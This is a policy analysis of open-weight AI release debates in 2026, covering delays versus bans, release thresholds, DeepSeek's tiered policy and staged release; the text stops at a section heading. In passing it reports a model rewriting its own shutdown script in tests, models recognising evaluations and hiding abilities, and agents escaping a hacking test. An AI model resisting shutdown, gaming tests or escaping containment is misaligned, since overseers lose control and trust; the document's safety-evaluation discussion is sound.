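Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, displacing Claude Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered similar steps in 2025, including a trade blacklist and an order making US companies liable for security breaches in Chinese models they hosted, but colleagues blocked these steps because they feared they would stifle innovation. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that the options after K3 included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business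 with the Chinese developers.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It had about 25 signatories at launch (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The 235 included Open Athena, Arcee AI and Reflection AI, which publish weights, but also Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed. Anthropic did not sign, and Dario Amodei published its reply on 27 July. The administration then backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

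The two texts agree on more than the publicity suggested:

| Question | The letter | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Should governments ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do open weights help access, competition and customers' control? | Yes | Yes, though competition perhaps only for some uses |
| How should governments treat distillation? | As a normal technique, with targeted measures against unlawful copying | With targeted measures, including a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
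| Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because more people can examine the model | Not necessarily |
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | It strengthens defence | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
| What should trigger restrictions? | "Real and demonstrated harms" | The results of compulsory tests before release |
| Should China be able to buy powerful chips? | Not discussed | No |

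The White House made a similar distinction about distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that officials accepted small-scale or authorised distillation as normal but described industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft.

Anthropic argued that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate US businesses. Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and publishing the weights does not change that risk. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

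Neither text discusses a fixed-length delay. Anthropic's compulsory tests would still delay some releases, because they would take time and a model might fail them. The letter warns against "premature restrictions" but doesn't specify whether these include testing before release.

Both sides had money at stake. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that open models could increase AI use and therefore Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia would also lose business under the chip controls that Anthropic wants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, accused the signatories of trying to make other companies' products cheap while keeping their own profitable. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this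 had ever been his goal. According to the New York Times, Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is compatible with Amodei's statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban, since chip controls and action against distillation are also restrictions.

### A delay compared with a ban

Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, and a new rule delays every capable release by another four. Users of open weights would still get every capability, but about eight months after it appeared in closed models. Under a permanent ban on releases above today's level, they would fall another month behind every month. If the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, the rule would leave these users about 5 points below where they would otherwise be, and the ban would leave them 42 points below after three years.

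AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects even to a constant gap between open and closed models. If open models always trail, every business that needs the best AI has to rent it from a few companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". It also argues that precautionary rules burden open developers more. Closed developers can comply with licensing and export rules because they control access to their models, whereas open developers may face liability for what strangers do with theirs. Exempting cheap or small models only delays the problem until an open model becomes good enough to lose its exemption.

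The essay argues that governments should permit open release by default and restrict it only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. It would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release if necessary, so it does not oppose all delay. Its August 2025 judgment that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is hard to defend for hacking, now that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into working attacks.

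The gap might grow, because open developers build on one another's work. If a developer needs a rival's weights before it can start a four-month project, a four-month delay doubles the time each step takes. But if the rival's published methods are enough, the delay need not slow the next model at all. Developers could reduce the slowdown by publishing their methods on time and delaying only the weights, although that would also help anyone training a dangerous model from scratch.

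A delay can also become permanent without anyone announcing a ban. By August 2025 Meta had postponed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep later ones closed. In 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company's new model, Muse Spark, was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. If a developer promised a release date, outsiders could at least see when it had missed it.

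### Concentrated power

Boaz Barak's *All Watched Over* (2026) explains why an AI safety researcher might still worry about restricting access. Hobbyists of the 1970s spread computing power by making machines small and cheap, whereas AI gets more capable through ever larger data centres. Barak, writing in a personal capacity, fears that the few organisations able to afford these will capture all the economic value they generate, or that people will hand control to AI systems for economic or military advantage. Barak writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself. Barak accepts that the risks of AI are real, but so were the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era, and Americans later decided that hunting them had taken away too much freedom.

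Barak lists America's weakness in open weights among the trends that make a decentralised future less likely, but does not propose a rule for releasing weights. Open weights can only partly solve the problem Barak describes, because the owner of a huge data centre can run far more copies of a downloaded model than anyone else. But releasing the weights does end the developer's control over who uses the model and how, and a delay lets the developer keep that control for a few more months.

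Those months would matter much more if AI took over AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, four months of exclusive use would allow as much progress as 40 months at today's pace. A short delay that seems harmless now could then give one company a decisive lead. Faster progress would also make a mistaken release more dangerous, so it strengthens the arguments both for and against delaying releases.

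Mowshowitz replies that releasing dangerous weights could itself lead to centralised control. If anyone could run a model capable of mass destruction, governments would have to watch everyone, which would mean partial mass surveillance at best and dictatorship at worst. On this view, withholding such a model would leave people freer than releasing it. The argument is persuasive only as a reason to delay models that dangerous.

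### Prices and competition

Open weights lower prices because several companies can host the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition between hosts, from Amazon to specialists such as Together AI, pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If the developer delayed releasing the weights, all these hosts would have to wait to offer the model.

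Delays might hurt customers less than companies that host other developers' models. At the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as Claude Opus in AISI's hacking tests. Customers could have had that saving through Z.ai's hosted service even if the weights had not been released. But a developer that is the only host can charge more, and companies that won't send their data to China can't use Z.ai's service at all. Rival hosts, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, which both signed the July letter, would lose months of business with each delay.

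Under a lasting ban, each new generation would be available only from its developer, and customers could no longer take a fine-tuned model to another host. If releases were only delayed, older open models would still limit what closed developers can charge, though less so if those models quickly became obsolete. If Moonshot had held back K3's weights for four months after its debut, the weights would have appeared in mid-November, after the company had finished K3.1 Pro.

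Today's low prices may not last in any case. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five explanations for China's strategy, including undermining the revenue of American frontier labs, cheaper training and the pursuit of prestige. If that strategy changed, models that people have already downloaded would stay cheap to run, but no developer is obliged to release new ones.

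### Safety and interpretability research

Outside researchers need a model's weights for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside the model. Greenblatt argued for tolerating some dangerous releases largely because they allow this kind of safety research.

However, much of this work does not need the newest weights. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, worked on models with at most 72 billion parameters, which a rule for frontier releases would probably not cover. A delay does more harm when a fault appears only in the most capable models. Outsiders would then start studying it months late, while customers were already using the model through its developer's service. Under a ban, outsiders might never study that fault directly.

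The best reply is that researchers could examine a model without a public release. Mowshowitz credits Neil Chowdhury with a recent version of this proposal, in which vetted researchers get "white-box" access to a model's internals. Sending them the files is risky, as Meta found when Llama 1 leaked, so letting them work on the developer's machines would be safer. Such access could greatly reduce how much a delay would hinder research, but the developer would choose its own examiners and might exclude critics. A government that required a delay could also require access for independent researchers.

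Even releasing weights immediately does not give researchers everything they need. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay argues that science and society need truly open-source models.

### Privacy and national independence

During a delay, a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own computers could keep using the previous open model, so it would lose some quality but no privacy. If it needed the new model immediately, it would have to send its data to the developer. A ban would make the choice between privacy and quality harder every year.

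Governments have a similar interest in running models themselves. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that most countries take sovereignty over models to mean being able to run, modify and govern them at home without depending on a foreign company's service or licence. By January, CNAS had counted 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. According to Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 50 of them involved language models. Of the 40 that disclosed how they worked, 23 built at least partly on someone else's open weights, most often Meta's Llama. Saudi Arabia, Greece and Chile all have Llama-based models.

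These projects rarely depend on the latest release. In September 2025 a university and a company in the United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a flagship national model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, although Qwen3 was already available. Llama was still the most common base by mid-2026, according to CNAS (2026), even though Meta had kept its newer Muse Spark closed. A delay of a few months would therefore do little harm to most national projects. A ban would leave them to use ageing models or pay to train their own from scratch, as 17 of the 40 had already chosen to do.

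They most need a supplier that cannot cut them off, and hosted access does not provide that. In 2026, US export controls temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the technology-policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models over American frontier models.

Chinese weights are only a partial answer. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting them uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms, where profit and influence come from selling the technology around a cheap product. A country can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but the model's successors may never be released openly. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce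 Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their best models, possibly including a bar on public release.

Beijing announced draft export controls in October. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS reads them as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights and considers what that would mean for sovereignty. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can close off the supply but is not doing so now. Foreign governments therefore face a possible ban they have no say in, which would hurt them far more than a delay with a published end date.

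### Users who move to less careful suppliers

If only the more careful developers delay their releases, users can switch to models from less careful ones. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A delay by American companies alone could therefore move people to riskier models without keeping anything from attackers.

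Some of those users might not come back. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to more adoption. Chavez's figures show a modest version of this in government projects. Qwen appeared in one project before 2025 and in one new project each quarter of that year, two in Thailand and one each in the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. These additions do not show that American delays drove users away, since Llama remained much more widely used. Users also tend to stay with a familiar model, which protects a developer that makes them wait, though it may still lose new users.

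This drawback of delaying would largely disappear if all the leading developers followed the same rule, and it shrinks as Chinese developers become more cautious. Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, and DeepSeek has promised stricter tests before its releases. The drawback would return if a developer ignored the rule and released an open model.

The Manhattan Institute blames the shift towards Chinese models mainly on price and on irregular American releases, which leave software developers unable to plan. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The Institute proposes granting this protection on the condition that the laboratories publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version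 has passed an independent risk evaluation.

The trade would turn an open-ended wait into one with an expected end, and it would give users an American alternative. But a gap would remain, because the best models would stay closed while competition grew among the models below them. Laboratories that did not want the antitrust protection could refuse to take part. Those that accepted it would cooperate with their main rivals, which could weaken competition at the frontier. The schedule would be least reliable for the most capable models, because they are the most likely to fail a risk evaluation.

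## Thresholds for deciding which weights may be released

A rule that delays only dangerous models needs a way to identify them before their weights are public. Governments, companies and researchers use or propose four kinds of threshold, based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do, how it compares with models people can already get, and how well society could cope with it.

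### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can classify models below it as posing systemic risk.

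Under the Act, the developer of an open-source model does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, provided it publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. This exemption does not apply to models above the systemic-risk threshold. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, while the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example is just above it.

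California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. At $2 per H100-hour, the chip time for a training run costs about $14 million at the EU's threshold and $140 million at California's. Neither law bans releasing the weights of models above its threshold.

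Training compute is easy to measure and predict. A model with 100 billion active parameters crosses 10²⁵ FLOP after about 16.7 trillion training tokens, so its developer knows before the run starts which rules will apply. The model also cannot influence the measurement, though it might influence a test of its behaviour.

Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and it gets worse as methods improve. Marin's switch to a mixture of experts made its training 3.6 times as efficient in practice. The same gain would cut a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold, with no loss of capability. Distillation can also give a small run some of the benefit of a much larger one. Compute can overstate danger too. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and many smaller models have since overtaken it. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable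 way to choose which models to test, but it shouldn't be used to decide which weights are safe to publish.

### Dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a model must not have, either at all or without extra protection. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies set the threshold at a level that would pose severe risk, then compare their test results with it. One example is OpenAI's "High" level for biology, which gpt-oss did not reach.

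Thresholds based on risk are much closer to what people worry about, but they are hard to define precisely. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Companies' own policies often fall short of that. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that important terms, such as "severe" and "acceptable", had no measurable conditions attached. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

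Each company also sets its own threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because the model might help people make biological weapons. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 the same month. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the new R1 outscored Opus 4 on a composite of general benchmarks, yet anyone could download it. General benchmarks do not measure skill with pathogens, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its score suggests, but the two companies had no common test to check this.

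For open weights, the test also has to cover what others could turn the model into, as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a closed model, because the developer gives up control over users. They allow that open-weight thresholds could rise over time if outside users prove good at finding threats.

### DeepSeek's comparison with existing models

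DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 relies mainly on the third kind of threshold, a comparison with other models. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes a 12-page summary covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that loss of control includes models that copy themselves, seek power, resist changes to their goals, or create and improve other AI systems on their own. The policy therefore treats AI systems building other AI systems as a risk to assess before release.

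In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available for that kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. On the second question, Liu reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to.

The company then compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers:

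| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis; strict mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; a test without provider-run safeguards; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
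| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome the company considers unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

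DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area and ignores its overall ranking. A model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at hacking would be rated L3 for cyberattacks, and that rating alone is enough to block the release of its weights. DeepSeek could still offer the model on its website, because hosted and downloadable versions need separate approvals. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

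A recent result shows why DeepSeek tests downloadable models with its own safeguards switched off. Concordia AI, which DeepSeek had commissioned to evaluate its V4-Pro-0813 model, published the results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. Testing only the hosted service would have understated the downloadable version's rate by more than a factor of three.

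*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, and neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai was among them. DeepSeek's policy is more specific than most, but its tiers rest on expert judgement rather than fixed scores. The company is required to record the safety margin for an L3 model only internally, and it has not promised to publish the full analysis. 程 lists measuring that margin among the unsolved problems. Outsiders will get a model card that lists the risk areas, summarises the test results and gives reasons for the release. They will see that DeepSeek judged the margin sufficient, but perhaps not how large it was.

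### How a relative threshold moves

Comparing models has practical advantages. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody can calculate reliably how likely a model is to cause one, but testers can find out whether it hacks better than another model. Developers can also learn something about their model's marginal risk from the comparison. However, every release changes the standard for the next.

Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on a test of dangerous ability and the best open-weight model scores 90. Under tiers like DeepSeek's, a new model that scores 99 is L2. If it passes the extra checks and its developer publishes the weights, the L1 ceiling rises from 90 to 99. A model that scores 95 then needs only the standard assessment, although before that release it would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

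The L3 floor moves too, whenever closed developers release something better. The table follows two rounds, using whole-number scores:

| Event | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Below 90 | 90–99 | 100 and above |
| Someone publishes weights that score 99 | Below 99 | 99 | 100 and above |
| A closed model reaches 110 | Below 99 | 99–109 | 110 and above |
| Someone publishes weights that score 109 | Below 109 | 109 | 110 and above |

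A model that scores 105 starts in the strictest tier and ends in the most lenient one, although it is just as dangerous as before. Nobody has broken a rule, and each new open-weight model was slightly weaker than an existing closed model. If the pattern continues, a purely relative rule will eventually permit any level of danger.

A fixed red line prevents this. Suppose the line is at 103 because testers have found that models scoring above it can take over well-defended company networks without help. The model that scores 99 passes. The model that scores 109 is L2 by comparison, but it fails the red-line analysis, so its weights stay private and the L1 ceiling remains at 99. DeepSeek's policy has this protection for L2 and L3, and the company also says it will record how much each release adds to the cumulative risk.

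The protection has a gap at L1. If another developer with no red line publishes the model that scores 109, DeepSeek's own model at 105 becomes L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, even though it exceeds the red line. To close the gap, DeepSeek would have to apply the red line in every tier. Even then, it could not undo the other developer's release. A fixed line therefore limits the whole field only if every leading developer adopts one.

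It is fair to ask what DeepSeek would achieve by holding back a model at 105 when anyone can download one at 109. Perhaps very little. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that have to hold for the extra release to leave the risk of misuse unchanged:

- Attackers know about the more dangerous model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both.

The researchers consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, since two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. A famous developer's model may also reach people who had never heard of the other model. The number of models and users matters even more for accidents and loss of control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, adding a second such model could roughly double the risk.

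Closed developers use similar comparisons. Williams and colleagues found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models when judging the risk of their own. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to act.

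The researchers see two ways for such clauses to weaken standards. One reckless company could set off a quick "race to the bottom" as others loosened their rules to keep up, or small increases in risk could add up unnoticed, as they can over successive open releases. They find it hard to imagine an aircraft maker persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people. European transport regulation does use a relative rule, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard gets stricter as transport gets safer. Open-weight models are instead compared with the most dangerous model anyone has published, which loosens the standard each time a more dangerous one is released.

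Tying L3 to closed models also has the odd effect of making the rule for open weights depend on how fast closed companies develop new models. Liu reports, for example, that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. If closed companies slow down, open developers will reach L3 sooner and face stricter checks, but if closed companies rush out new models, the L3 floor will rise and more open-weight releases will fall into L2.

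### Society's readiness

The fourth kind of threshold depends on the world into which a model is released. Tse and colleagues, in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, assess a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, for what, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless operators and the model's own behaviour.
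- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights after altering them.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three dimensions together determine how much risk a release creates. A release crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society can absorb, which is determined by its resilience. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this comparison and recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark for each dimension.

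DeepSeek's L1 ceiling rises because somebody has published a stronger model. This threshold also rises, but for the better reason that people have built defences.

Readiness is also the hardest of the four to measure. Officials could track the share of DNA orders that companies screen, or how many weeks a software patch takes to reach most users, but no agreed scale combines such figures. Özcan and colleagues recommend that governments set up national systems for reporting AI incidents and hold exercises that simulate attacks with open-weight models. Both would supply some of the missing evidence.

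Even with good measurements, an assessment made in Beijing or Brussels may be too optimistic for many of the places where people will use the model, because weights spread to every country, including those with weak defences. Defences can also weaken after the release. If a government stops paying for DNA screening, an old model becomes more dangerous again, and nobody can withdraw it.

### Zones and tiers

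A threshold also needs a consequence. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that people have stripped of safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the files take extra measures | Release in stages, limit access to vetted or approved users, or offer hosted access while evaluating the weights |
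| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because a developer cannot manage a tolerable risk through its own service once the weights are public. The framework therefore includes steps short of full release, such as those Z.ai took with GLM-5.3. If a model is found after release to belong in the red zone, society can rely only on its other defences.

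Tse and colleagues also compare models with the closed frontier, but unlike DeepSeek, they use the comparison to decide how much testing a model gets. A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while one well below it can have a simplified evaluation. The red lines then determine whether the developer may publish the model. This division largely avoids the moving-threshold problem, since a rising frontier cannot move a model out of the red zone. Some of the problem remains, because a model well below a very dangerous frontier could itself be dangerous and would get only the simplified evaluation. Under the framework, developers should periodically review whether the accumulated effect of past releases should change the threshold.

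Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose similar tiers. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical researchers apply for UK Biobank data. Others could work with it in a sandbox without access to the weights. A model that cannot be released safely would be withheld.

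CFG requires developers to show that a model is safe before opening it. It accepts that some models may eventually be too capable for any safe tier, leaving "most of the world without access to them". The policy would restrict those models indefinitely, with the same drawbacks as a ban. The proposal sets no cut-offs, so its effect depends on where others set them. CFG would give much of that work to government AI safety institutes.

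### Who does the measuring

DeepSeek itself decides which tier each of its models belongs to. It separates the teams that test models from those that release them. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. Staff know the model best and have full access to it, but they work for a company that gains from releasing it. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

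An outside evaluator reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it. Concordia AI published an unflattering result about V4-Pro-0813 even though DeepSeek had commissioned the work. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a different one next time. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises an earlier release decision for relying on "a moving target" and an internal framework without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, so outsiders could only take their word that the models were safe.

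Government institutes are more independent, and they can draw on classified information about real threats. Özcan and colleagues suggest that these institutes work with specialists in each danger, as the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban does with its Scientific Advisory Board. But specialists will not always agree on how urgent a danger is. In 2025 the US National Academies and RAND each studied AI and biological weapons, and both concluded that current systems could not create such a weapon without expert help. But RAND warned that general models were rapidly approaching expert level, while the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools and treated general models mostly as a future concern. A threshold based on one report could be much stricter than a threshold based on the other.

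Relative thresholds also require a developer to measure other developers' models. This is easier for the border between L1 and L2, because anyone can download the strongest open-weight model and test it in the same way as the new one. The border between L2 and L3 depends on what closed models can do, and DeepSeek can test those only through services that refuse dangerous requests. If those refusals lower the closed models' scores, DeepSeek will place the frontier too low and treat its own model too strictly. It could use the closed developers' published scores instead, but Williams and colleagues warn that these may be incomplete, come from incompatible tests or exaggerate a model's performance. If the scores are exaggerated, DeepSeek could place the frontier too high and classify a dangerous model as L2.

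The choice of test can also decide a model's tier. GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models on CyberGym but trailed both on ExploitBench. Measured against those two models, it would have been L3 on CyberGym and below L3 on ExploitBench. A developer that wants to publish such a model's weights has an incentive to pick ExploitBench.

Random error also matters when models' scores are close together. If each score is accurate to within 3 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is accurate only to within about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²). The model at 99 in the earlier example could easily be as capable as the closed model at 100. Taken literally, its score puts it in L2, but a cautious developer would treat any model scoring above about 95 as L3 until they had better evidence.

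### Models that recognise tests

More testing reduces random error, but not the error that arises when a model behaves differently during tests. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

This affects tests of behaviour most. A test can answer DeepSeek's second question, whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability, only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a shutdown test might comply for that reason alone. Concordia AI's 40 per cent could therefore be too low, or too high if the model treated the scenario as a game with nothing real at stake.

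Tests of ability are harder for the model to distort, particularly when the testers have the weights. They can examine what happens inside the network, and they can fine-tune the model to perform as well as possible at hacking or biology, which should bring out most skills it had been hiding. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss this way. Every developer can do this with its own model before release, but DeepSeek cannot fine-tune the closed models it uses as a reference. If a closed model hides some of its ability, the measured frontier will again be too low, which makes DeepSeek's rule stricter than intended. Under a fixed red line, by contrast, a developer whose model hides an ability will overestimate the safety margin and may publish the weights.

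A developer can allow for this by requiring a wider margin when it suspects that a model has recognised the test, and by giving more weight to what the model can do than to how well it behaved. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to retest the affected parts whenever they materially change a model's training data, tools or form of release. An old result may no longer apply to the new version, and the developer has to check this before anyone can download it.

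## How staged release works

In a staged release, the developer gives more people access in steps and checks the results before each new one. According to the essay *Staged release*, the term has changed meaning. In 2019 OpenAI used it for publishing weaker versions of GPT-2, its text generator, before the full one. Now it usually means first opening a hosted service to a few users or with a few features. For an open-weight model, the full sequence runs from internal use to public weights, though few developers use every step.

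### What the developer can see and take back

| Step | What the developer can observe | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Everything the model does, if staff log it | The whole model |
| Vetted testers, on the developer's machines | Every request and who made it | Any tester's access |
| Hosted access for customers | Every request, though far too many to read | Any account, or the whole service |
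| Controlled downloads | Who received the files | Future downloads and the legal right to use the model |
| Public weights | Download counts, and altered copies that people post | Nothing that people have already copied |

During internal use, staff can test the worst the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such testing can itself be dangerous. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Before inviting outsiders, a developer should have the results of worst-case tests and good reason to think that its isolated test environment can contain the model.

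Vetted testers look for problems that staff missed, and defenders among them can search their own software for flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The developer should move to the next stage only if the testers found no unacceptable ability and the makers of the affected software have had a chance to fix the worst flaws.

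While a model is hosted, its developer can see how thousands of strangers use it, including those who try to misuse it. But filters protect only the hosted version. If they block many requests for working malware, the developer learns how many people would try this with a downloaded copy. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore needs to test what the blocked requests would have achieved.

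With controlled downloads, the developer approves each recipient. Hugging Face lets publishers hide a model's files until they have reviewed a request. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page, uses this feature to reproduce the application form for Z.ai's security partners. Recipients can discover what retraining brings out of the model, but the developer hears only what they choose to report and cannot delete their copies. The evidence for this step should therefore be nearly as strong as for public release, unless the developer trusts every recipient to protect the files.

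After a model's public release, its developer gets little information about how people use it. As of 6 September, GLM-5.3's model card on Hugging Face listed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, along with 3 fine-tuned and 37 compressed versions, but these figures don't show what anyone did with the model.

### Six schedules

| Model | Announced | Full weights public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
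| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | 264 days |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | January 2025 | None |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Late August 2026 | About 14 days |

OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In May it also published sample texts from all four sizes, which researchers could use to train detectors for machine-written text before anyone outside OpenAI had the largest model. Staging by size works only if the small versions give a fair idea of what the large one will do, which is doubtful for abilities that appear only in large models.

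Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the next three models on the day they announced them. A same-day release can follow careful testing, as it did with gpt-oss, but it gives outside defenders no time to prepare unless they had access before the announcement.

Moonshot opened K3 to customers 11 days before it released the weights. The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, tested the model during that time and published joint results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

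### GLM-5.3's two weeks

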